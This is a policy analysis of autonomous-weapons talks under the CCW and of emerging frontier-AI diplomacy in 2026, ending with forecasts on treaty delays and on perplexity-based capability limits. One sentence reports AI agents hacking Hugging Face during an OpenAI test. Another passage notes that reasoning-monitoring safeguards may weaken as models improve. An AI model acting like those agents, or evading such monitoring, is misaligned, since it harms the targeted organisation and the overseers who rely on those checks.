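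The group has two years for the task. It will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026).

Russia could have refused this mandate too. It had told the preparatory committee that taking the subject to another forum would be counterproductive, and a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations only a month before. Complete failure in Geneva would have given supporters of a treaty a good reason to take the talks to another forum. The prospect of a vote elsewhere may have weakened Russia's veto, as it weakened the veto of the Arms Trade Treaty's opponents. This is an inference from the timing, since Russia has not said that this is why it did not refuse.

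### What "elaborate" changes

The verb in the group's mandate will not determine what delegates do in meetings. In den Bosch described the September elements as the product of "sustained negotiation and compromise", although the group's mandate had been only to formulate them. The parties had also already used "elaborate" in 2021. The larger change is in what the group has to elaborate. It could have fulfilled its 2021 mandate with a list of good practices, but it now has to produce one instrument.

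Some reports word the agreement differently. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the French-language broadcaster RTS, gives the agreed word as "develop". This is probably a translation of the French *élaborer*, a common term for drawing up a treaty.

Other mandates show that the verb alone does little to determine whether talks produce a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 it adopted a binding treaty. In 2007 the CCW's parties gave an earlier expert group a mandate to "negotiate" a proposal on cluster munitions, but those talks collapsed in 2011 without a protocol.

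The cybercrime resolution called for a convention, but the parties in Geneva chose the word "instrument", which can mean anything from a treaty to a code of conduct.

The new mandate gives the group authority to draft rules, but a delegation can still object that clauses on ratification or entry into force assume a treaty, which nobody has agreed to write. To produce a binding protocol, the group must agree by consensus on the text and on recommending that it become a protocol, and the convention's parties must then adopt it by consensus. A mandate to negotiate a protocol would have settled the form at the start.

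Governments usually accept stricter wording in a text that does not bind them. For example, if a draft requires users to be able to predict a weapon's effects, a state that expects a political declaration may agree, then oppose turning the text into a binding protocol. A state that fears a protocol may instead weaken the requirement in advance, which would leave a weak rule even if the instrument ends up voluntary. Switzerland and France have both suggested mixing binding and non-binding provisions, which would let delegates decide separately whether each rule should bind.

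A government that had joined a consensus to "negotiate" a protocol and then rejected every proposal would have to explain itself. Under the agreed wording, it can say that it only promised to help work out a text. The wording makes less difference legally because, on the reasoning in *Bolivia v. Chile*, a decision that gives a group of experts a task is unlikely to create a duty for each party to negotiate, even if it uses the word "negotiate".

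The talks are still preparatory by the usual marker, because they have no mandate to negotiate. But over the next two years they may be hard to distinguish in substance from a treaty negotiation.

### What is now hard to reverse

The September elements have no legal force. On the last day of the session, Türkiye said that they neither created new legal obligations nor altered existing ones, according to a United Nations transcript. Panama, which wants a treaty, also called them non-binding. The expert group asked the conference to endorse them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

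The 2019 guiding principles and the General Assembly's resolutions are also not legally binding. Secretary-General António Guterres's call for a treaty by the end of 2026 was only an appeal.

Some choices are nonetheless difficult to undo:

| Subject | Where it stood after September 2026 | What a state would need to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the weapons | Agreed, with praise from the United States | An explanation for reopening a point that took a decade |
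| Two-part approach | Prohibit some systems and regulate others | A different structure that all parties prefer |
| Human judgement and control | Agreed as necessary for complying with the law, with few practical details | For more detail, the consent of states that want to choose their own methods |
| Predictability and explainability | Removed | The consent of the states that removed them |
| Legal form | Open | Consensus on a recommendation, then on adoption |

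The description of the weapons is probably the most secure element. Without it, delegates could argue indefinitely about what they were regulating, and a government that wanted a different definition would now have to explain why it accepted this one. Løvold complains that the November decision gives the instrument no clear content. Supporters of the elements may therefore have to defend them again, but no other text has been through the same process.

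States have agreed on the two-part approach, but they can still disagree about whether it should contain any new rule. France described the approach as a confirmed result of the group's work. Russia joined the consensus but said a week later that it saw no case for new prohibitions. These positions are compatible if the prohibitions only repeat what the law of war already forbids. A ban on weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians would add little to existing law, but the ban the Red Cross wants, on systems that directly target people, would add a great deal.

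The deletions may outlast much of the agreed text, because under consensus a single delegation can block a paragraph and every delegation must agree to restore it. Switzerland wants the missing elements to remain under consideration, and Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Both may raise these points again before 2028, but the states that objected in September can object again just as easily.

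### "Significant achievement" or "watered-down mandate"

Nakamitsu called the November decision a "significant achievement". She acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026, but argued that the parties at least had a mandate to elaborate one within two years and that a binding treaty was still possible. Thöni agreed, and said the decision showed that diplomacy could still produce results in a divided world.

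Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said it postponed the problem for two more years. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It urged states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and to restrict the rest. A diplomat from a country that supports new rules told the Cyprus Mail that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse.

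These judgments rest on different comparisons. The decision is progress over the mandates of 2021 and 2023, because the parties had never before agreed to produce an instrument. But it falls well short of what campaigners had asked for the week before. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year timeframe, the word "negotiate" and a binding protocol, and the decision includes none of these.

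The campaigners have the stronger argument about time. The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. If it keeps that pace, it will have 20 days to produce the instrument, less than the five weeks delegates had in Rome to finish the statute of the International Criminal Court. Meanwhile, armies are adopting the weapons, and governments will find it harder to give up systems their forces already depend on. Nakamitsu seemed aware of this, since she asked countries to start work as early as the following Monday.

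Nakamitsu's case depends on what the group does with its new task. The change from "elements" to "an instrument" will have mattered if the group has a complete draft in 2027 and delegates are arguing about individual articles. If the group is still discussing how existing law applies, which the United States would like to examine further, the parties will have renewed the old talks and changed only the wording of the task.

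### The route through the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty have been developing an alternative at the UN General Assembly in New York. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution, and that officials from 96 countries attended the consultations the following May. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

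Support has therefore stayed about the same while the request has become much stronger. The 2024 vote also helps distinguish deliberate delay from unintended delay. Russia supported further talks in Geneva, where it had a veto, but opposed even consultations in New York, where it did not. The United States was not among the three opponents, so the vote provides less evidence of its intentions.

The 163 votes do not mean that 163 states would leave the CCW. South Africa told the preparatory committee that it wanted a clear negotiating mandate, but warned in the same speech against moving the subject elsewhere. South Korea and India also worried about competing sets of rules. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that governments weigh many considerations they rarely express in the debate, so the choice looks like a simple one between negotiating a treaty and not negotiating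 one.

The Assembly's main attraction is that no single state could stop the talks there. A majority could set a deadline and adopt a text by vote, as the Assembly did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. All 193 UN members could take part, including those that never joined the convention. Delegates could also consider police use of autonomous weapons and restore the references to human rights and ethics that the expert group removed.

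Supporters might lose the participation of the countries that make the weapons. Diplomats warned in 2021 that a ban would be of little use if only countries without autonomous weapons joined it. Russia and the United States could ignore a treaty they had voted against, and they might feel less bound by the description of autonomous weapons that they had accepted in Geneva.

Campaigners answer by citing the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which like-minded governments negotiated outside the CCW. They argue that those treaties stigmatised the weapons even among states that did not join. The precedent has since weakened, because Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the mine treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined it. A country may leave a ban if an armed neighbour has not joined. Mines are also easier to recognise than autonomy, which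 can depend on software that an inspector never sees.

A treaty without the main producers of autonomous weapons could still restrict its own members, discourage exports to them and give other governments a standard to cite. It would do more to slow the spread of these weapons to new countries than to restrain the armies that already have them, so whether it is worth losing the producers depends on which aim matters more.

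Supporters of negotiations could also act within the convention, because Article 8 lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. A majority is 65 of the 128 parties, and 70 have said they want negotiations. Panama raised the option at the preparatory committee. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Supporters probably have the votes to call a conference, but Russia could still prevent it from adopting anything.

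## Where frontier AI talks stand in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no international body appears to have a mandate to negotiate a treaty on frontier AI. All current diplomacy is therefore preparatory, and some of it may not be aimed at a treaty. The UN runs a forum for discussion, leaders have published several appeals, and Britain wants the G20, a group of the largest economies, to agree on a "compact" in November 2027. The United States and China deal with AI mainly in talks with each other.

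Most of this activity began in the last three months. Over the summer, AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, as Aguirre (2026) recalls in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. At the UN in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, gave that count in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

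### The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In 2025, the UN General Assembly passed resolution 79/325, which created a scientific panel to supply evidence on AI and a forum to discuss it, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both ideas came from the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital policy. Governments agreed on the panel and the forum although some had wanted light rules and others stronger safeguards, according to the United Nations Foundation (2026), a charity that supports the UN's work. The foundation considers the informal briefings around those negotiations a prerequisite for their success, though it organised some of them itself.

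The panel has 40 members and a three-year remit. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented a preliminary report in July 2026. They declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which matters for any future treaty.

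The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. All 193 UN members could take part, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI.

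Accounts differ on the American role. Tanner and colleagues report that a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke about adoption and economic growth. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, refer to the absence of the United States, but also say it stayed outside "or peripheral to" the event. Tanner and colleagues' account is more specific and probably right, but a speech by an adviser is only a small commitment.

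The Dialogue's purpose is to "deliberate", and its product is a summary by the co-chairs. Governments do not negotiate the wording of such a summary, so none of them has to defend it later. CADE reports that the Dialogue's summary covers human rights, the protection of children, international cooperation, the gap in access to AI, and areas where views seemed to be converging.

In preparation, the co-chairs consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose first priority was capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack computing power, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. A treaty that deals only with dangerous models would therefore not meet the main request of many of the states whose votes it would need.

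Aneja and Gupta object that the Dialogue has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They are right, but the General Assembly could still give that task to another body. The more immediate limit is time, because the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, when governments will also review the Global Digital Compact. Unless the Assembly renews the mandate, the Dialogue will end while the panel that supplies its evidence is still working.

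### The Norwegian-Finnish call and Singapore's idea

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The initial list had 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Many news reports mistakenly referred to 22 countries. By 20 November, the list had grown to 32 states and the Commission.

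The signatories make three requests, in language of varying strength. They want companies to develop safety protocols with "mandatory" testing before release and independent evaluation. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems reach certain capability levels.

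The leaders do not say who would make testing mandatory. A company can promise to test its models, but only a government can require all companies to do so. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) also points out that the text creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

Every signatory from a national government is a head of state, head of government or foreign minister, so each had the authority to commit their country. But they only called for action, and under the reasoning in *Bolivia v. Chile*, a text in which leaders ask others to explore an option creates no duty to negotiate.

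Some of this vagueness was deliberate. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), a Greek report that draws on a Politico interview, Stubb personally prefers a UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. He left the body's form open so that governments with reservations about the UN would not stay away. The organisers also decided not to ask for a slowdown or pause in AI development.

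Stubb hopes that the United States and China will eventually join the call. Neither had signed at the launch, nor had Britain or France. The day after publication, US President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The call has no follow-up meeting. Støre instead wants the G7 and the G20 to take the discussion further.

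On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states must "explore all options, including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention sets out principles and institutions and usually leaves detailed obligations to later agreements, as the 1992 climate convention did.

Garekar (2026) reports the speech under the headline *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, but Balakrishnan was more tentative, presenting the convention as one idea among several. He also thought it too late to halt AI development, because of great-power rivalry and the money at stake. Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan made a similar appeal for a common legal framework. Garekar mentions no draft, date or sponsor for Singapore's idea, so other governments have nothing yet to accept or refuse.

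Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. When reporters asked his AI minister whether Canada was leading that effort, the minister pointed to domestic legislation and to Canadian funding for Bengio's research. A government risks almost nothing by suggesting an institution in September if nobody expects that government to write the founding text.

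### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron went further by asking AI companies to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security alongside governments. The call concluded a meeting of about 50 participants that he chaired on 9 November, held partly by video. The meeting continued contacts between leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian in June.

The first signatories were six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reports this list from the Canadian prime minister's office. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* also names Japan, which took part in the meeting but is not on the Canadian list. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state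 and government and 11 "AI leaders".

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent both attended, but neither country was among the first signatories of the Paris Call. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that China, Google and Meta had not signed either. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did sign, so the Paris Call includes several of the main American developers but not the US government.

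The signatories "commit" to things, a stronger verb than in the September texts. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad de la IA* (2026) sets out who promised what:

| Who | What they promised |
|---|---|
| Governments, developers and researchers | A common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks |
| All signatories | To publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository, and to improve early warning and incident reporting |
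| Developers | To disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and have ways to shut the models down |
| Governments | To clarify liability for large-scale harm, including across borders, and provide confidential channels for whistleblowers |

The evaluations should cover cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks. The signatories also agreed to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, but again did not commit to creating one.

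Global News describes the Paris Call as non-binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told the outlet that he had nothing against the content but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up. The French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Companies cannot normally be parties to a treaty, so governments would have to rewrite the Paris Call before turning it into one.

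The Paris principles could still put pressure on companies, even though no law obliges companies to sign them. In a video message to a later summit, Macron argued that accepting the principles should be a condition for access to markets. If a large group of countries did this, a developer that refused to sign would lose sales. So far this is only Macron's proposal.

### The Bridgetown summit

In mid-September 2026, Guterres said there was not enough time to prepare a summit on AI for the following week at the UN, but that a serious summit made sense "at the right moment", according to Associated Press' *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). On 23 November, he and Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown.

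The organisers expected about 150 participants, some online, including ministers from Norway and Finland, company executives, members of the UN panel and heads of national AI safety institutes. They also expected Chinese experts, and the United States was to send a senior diplomat. The agenda left out military uses of AI, and the organisers planned no negotiated outcome.

Guterres used the summit to propose a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Gill had described it three days earlier: "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". In his account, countries would use it to build their own national systems for AI safety. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026) lists what Guterres wanted it to include:

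- safety measures that countries have in common
- similar methods of testing
- well-defined standards and safeguards
- a minimum of transparency
- checks on advanced models by independent evaluators
- help for countries to put all this into practice

Reports differ on what Guterres asked states to do. In allAfrica's report, which comes from the UN's news service, he called on them to "begin discussions". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged them to develop the framework within a year. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*, which quotes him from AFP, also reports that he asked for a framework in the next year.

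Guterres may have called both for discussions and for a finished document, since he spoke several times that day. The difference matters for anyone judging progress in November 2027, because a single meeting would satisfy a request for discussions alone. It is also unclear which body would write the document.

According to Xinhua, the summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of computer chips. This focus on capacity fits the priority that governments expressed before the Geneva Dialogue better than a text about frontier models alone would.

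Guterres leaves office at the end of December and has said he will recommend that his successor pay particular attention to AI. A new secretary-general can drop the framework with little damage to their reputation, because they did not propose it. If states want it to survive, the safest course would be a General Assembly resolution that gives the task to a named body and sets a deadline.

### Britain's G20 proposal and the Geneva summit

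Britain has announced a more definite plan, although it has not yet published a text. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his four "guardrails":

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
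2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham had been working towards this since at least September, when he promised to seek agreement on one global set of principles and standards, according to Diena.lt's *JK pirmininkaujant G20 bus dirbama prie DI saugumo standartų*. On the day of the Paris Call, he told Macron's meeting that AI would be at the top of the G20 agenda, according to the Downing Street release *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026).

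The word "compact" leaves the legal form open. Governments have used it for non-binding texts such as the Global Digital Compact, and Burnham has not called for a treaty.

Next, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, is to publish technical details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 summit in Miami this month. If other governments start from that paper, Britain will have written the first draft before anyone has agreed to negotiate. They could also ignore it, since it has no formal status yet.

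The leaders' summit will take place in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* reports that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait until then to act.

The G20 has an advantage over the September and Paris appeals because the United States and China are both members. But it normally works by consensus, so either country could weaken or block the text. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump said in an online post in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A compact without the United States would be a visible failure for Burnham, which gives Washington some influence over its content before talks begin.

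In June 2027, Geneva will host the next AI summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. It will have no more authority to negotiate a treaty than the earlier summits had, unless governments agree otherwise beforehand. It falls a month after the second UN Dialogue and five months before Manchester, so governments could use it to compare any drafts that exist by then.

### Separate organisations led by China and the United States

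The most formal step of the year may have been the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed it at a conference in Shanghai in July. Chinese Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organisation in 2025, and its provisional headquarters is in Shanghai.

An agreement that founds an international organisation is usually a treaty, so it could create stronger legal obligations than any of the appeals, though its signatories may still need to ratify it. But Chinese officials present the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation, and a duty to support such a platform would not require states to limit frontier models or negotiate limits on them.

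The United States leads a different group, Pax Silica, which deals with supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Its founding declaration is non-binding and had 24 signatories by the summer. At the group's June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI growth.

Some governments have joined more than one camp. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Norwegian-Finnish call in September. Those commitments are compatible as long as they remain general. A rule that delayed the release of new models would make it harder to support both.

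### What the United States and China say they agreed

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. In separate statements, both governments then announced that they would hold talks on AI and set up a channel for AI-related incidents.

According to the White House account reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the two sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred term. They would create an "SI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. They would also create a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", but Berkowitz notes that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

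The Chinese foreign ministry's statement was one page long and gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The ABC article confirms the incident channel and the November dialogue but does not mention any agreement to use the term "super intelligence". The ministry also announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on preventing and managing military crises.

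Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of this commitment from the interview: that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

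An army that let a drone choose and attack a single vehicle would break the first version of the rule, but probably not the second. Bessent's description is also an American account, and his television remarks cannot commit China. The report does not mention whether the dialogue planned for November took place.

These announcements probably have little legal effect. The September statements were separate and differently worded, like the 1986 communiqués, which the ICJ found did not oblige Chile to negotiate. A signed document that specified which incidents each country must report, and how quickly, would be much harder to dismiss as a summary of talks.

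The announcements may matter more politically. They followed a summit between the two leaders, and an incident channel is mostly a coordination problem, since both governments want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. The pledge experiments suggest that promises last longer in such cases. But Bessent insisted that American companies must keep their technological lead and that the agreement on military uses did not affect the competition with China, and nothing either side has announced would slow that competition.

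### How far each process commits its participants

The next table applies the four senses of "binding". The judgements about political damage are inferences, since no government has yet left any of these processes.

| Process and next date | In law | Through procedure | Through wording | Politically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue (May 2027) | No duty to adopt rules | A resolution limits both bodies' tasks and terms | Only a chairs' summary | Little cost; governments mainly attend |
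| Norwegian-Finnish call (no date) | An appeal | Creates no body | Names three tasks for a possible institution | Some cost to leaders who signed by name |
| Singapore's idea (no date) | A minister's suggestion | None | Only a title | Almost none |
| Paris Call (no date announced) | Non-binding | No timetable or sanctions announced | The most detailed commitments | Some cost now; more for companies if states restrict market access |
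| Bridgetown framework (by late 2027, in the stronger version) | Not intended as a treaty | No clear drafting body | Six elements | Little cost, especially to Guterres's successor |
| Manchester Compact (Miami this month, Manchester in November 2027) | Nothing agreed yet | Consensus would let one member block it | Britain is preparing the first paper | Greatest for Britain as host |
| Geneva summit (June 2027) | Nothing agreed yet | No known mandate to negotiate | No known draft | Depends on what leaders announce |
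| US-China talks (dialogue due by November 2026) | Probably no duty | Needs both sides to continue | Two separate statements | Considerable, since both leaders took part |

A government could leave any of these processes today without obvious legal consequences. It would find it harder to stop the other governments from developing standards, which companies might then have to meet to sell in their markets.

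### What has narrowed and what remains open

Independent evaluation and incident reporting appear in the Norwegian-Finnish call, the Paris Call, the Bridgetown proposals and Burnham's guardrails. This overlap could mean that governments are converging on the core of a treaty, or that the same governments are repeating themselves. Five of the first six governments to sign the Paris Call had already signed the Norwegian-Finnish call, and Norway and Finland also sent ministers to Bridgetown.

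Both explanations are probably partly true, because Guterres and Burnham arrived at similar lists without having signed either call. But the governments that agree so far are ones that want international oversight, so their agreement is little evidence of whether the United States or China would accept an inspector.

Organisers chose some of the other limits and documented those choices. Gill said that the Bridgetown framework was not a treaty, and Guterres stressed there that no single model would suit every country, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the Paris meeting that states could monitor models in different ways. This does not mean that these governments would reject a treaty, as they may have wanted to start with something more countries could accept.

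The organisers excluded military uses of AI at Bridgetown, but no decision prevents a future frontier AI treaty from covering them. Aneja and Gupta found that the Geneva Dialogue had also largely neglected AI in warfare. States already discuss autonomous weapons elsewhere, and the United States and China have discussed military AI with each other.

| Subject | What has narrowed | What remains open | Documented choice or inference? |
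|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | The September and Paris texts refer to "frontier" models; the White House prefers "super intelligence" | Which models count, and who decides | The wording is documented; a shared definition does not yet exist |
| Pace of development | The Norwegian-Finnish organisers did not ask for a pause, and Singapore thinks it is too late for one | Whether rules could delay a particular model | Documented for these governments; wider agreement is inferred |
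| Military uses | Left out at Bridgetown | Whether a treaty would cover them | Documented for one summit; a general exclusion is inferred |
| National frameworks | UN officials want a framework that countries adapt for themselves | Whether any minimum rules would apply everywhere | Documented |
| Who attends | Company executives now sit beside heads of government, and in Paris they signed the same text | Whether the United States and China would join a treaty, and what role companies would have | Attendance is documented; lasting influence is inferred |
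| Core measures | Independent evaluation and incident reporting recur in four sets of proposals | Who would inspect, who would pay and what would be compulsory | The overlap is documented; acceptance by other states is inferred |
| Institution | The Norwegian-Finnish signatories want UN members to explore one | Its forum, legal form, powers and voting rule | Stubb deliberately left the form open; the rest is undecided |

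## How drift could shape frontier AI rules, and how to limit it

States have not begun to negotiate a treaty on frontier AI. The effects of drift described under the next three headings are therefore forecasts based on patterns from earlier talks, and any of them could be wrong.

### Forecast: rules that arrive too late

Suppose the UN General Assembly votes in December 2027 to open negotiations on the training-run reporting treaty. The length of each step in the table comes from a real treaty. The table also shows what happens if states first renew their preparatory talks three times.

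| Step | Mandate in 2027 | After three one-year renewals | Basis for the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | December 2027 | December 2030 | Assumed |
| Adoption | December 2029 | December 2032 | About two years, as for the Council of Europe's AI convention |
| Entry into force | September 2031 | September 2034 | 21 months, as for the Arms Trade Treaty |

METR, an American research group that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long a human programmer would take. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, while the treaty in the table takes 45 months from mandate to entry into force. The 12-hour figure is rough because the model solved some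 of METR's hardest tasks. The plausible range is 5 to 66 hours, and even five hours would be a 75-fold increase.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, put the doubling time of AI capabilities at seven months in software development and five in cybersecurity. If those rates held for 45 months, capabilities would grow about 86-fold and 512-fold. At half the speed, they would still grow about 9-fold and 23-fold. The larger figures are not literal predictions, since progress could slow down or speed up. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

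A late treaty could require safeguards that no longer work. For example, drafters might oblige developers to monitor a model's written reasoning, which is now one of the main ways to check what it is doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects current auditing methods to become less reliable as models improve, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He also thinks AI could bring many fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, before the committee in this example would have met. By 2031, developers might comply with the monitoring rule but learn very little about what their models are doing.

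The treaty might also cover the wrong countries. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones. If that gap stays the same, they will match the best American models of December 2027 by the middle of 2028, when the committee will have barely started. Developers in other countries may also have reached that level by the time the treaty takes effect.

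Governments can move faster than this when they want to. In the 1940s, they began applying GATT provisionally 14 months after deciding to hold tariff talks. They can also regulate AI at home while they negotiate, so the forecast covers the treaty, not all rules on frontier AI.

### Forecast: an early measure that sticks

A treaty that limits frontier models has to define them, and the first usable definition may become the default. One candidate is based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's Pachocki proposed on 22 November 2026 as a common metric for developers.

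Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimate how likely each possible next token is. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, on text the model has not seen in training:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N tokens

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores mean better prediction. At 0.91, roughly GPT-4's score, a model typically gives the right token a probability of 40 per cent, and at 0.69, 50 per cent. Pachocki reports that striking abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8. He expects more between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be.

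OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

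Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks to using it as a limit. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists them: loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change the measured loss through their choice of training and test format, and a cap would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

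Kaplan compared loss with scores on a capability index for several OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

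Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, and the sum in the formula is 1,040 for both. One company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and scores 0.80, while the other splits it into 1,600 and scores 0.65. Under a limit of 0.70, only the second would have to stop.

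Measuring per byte of text would remove this distortion but would not prevent deliberate gaming. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, write that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would look weaker than it was.

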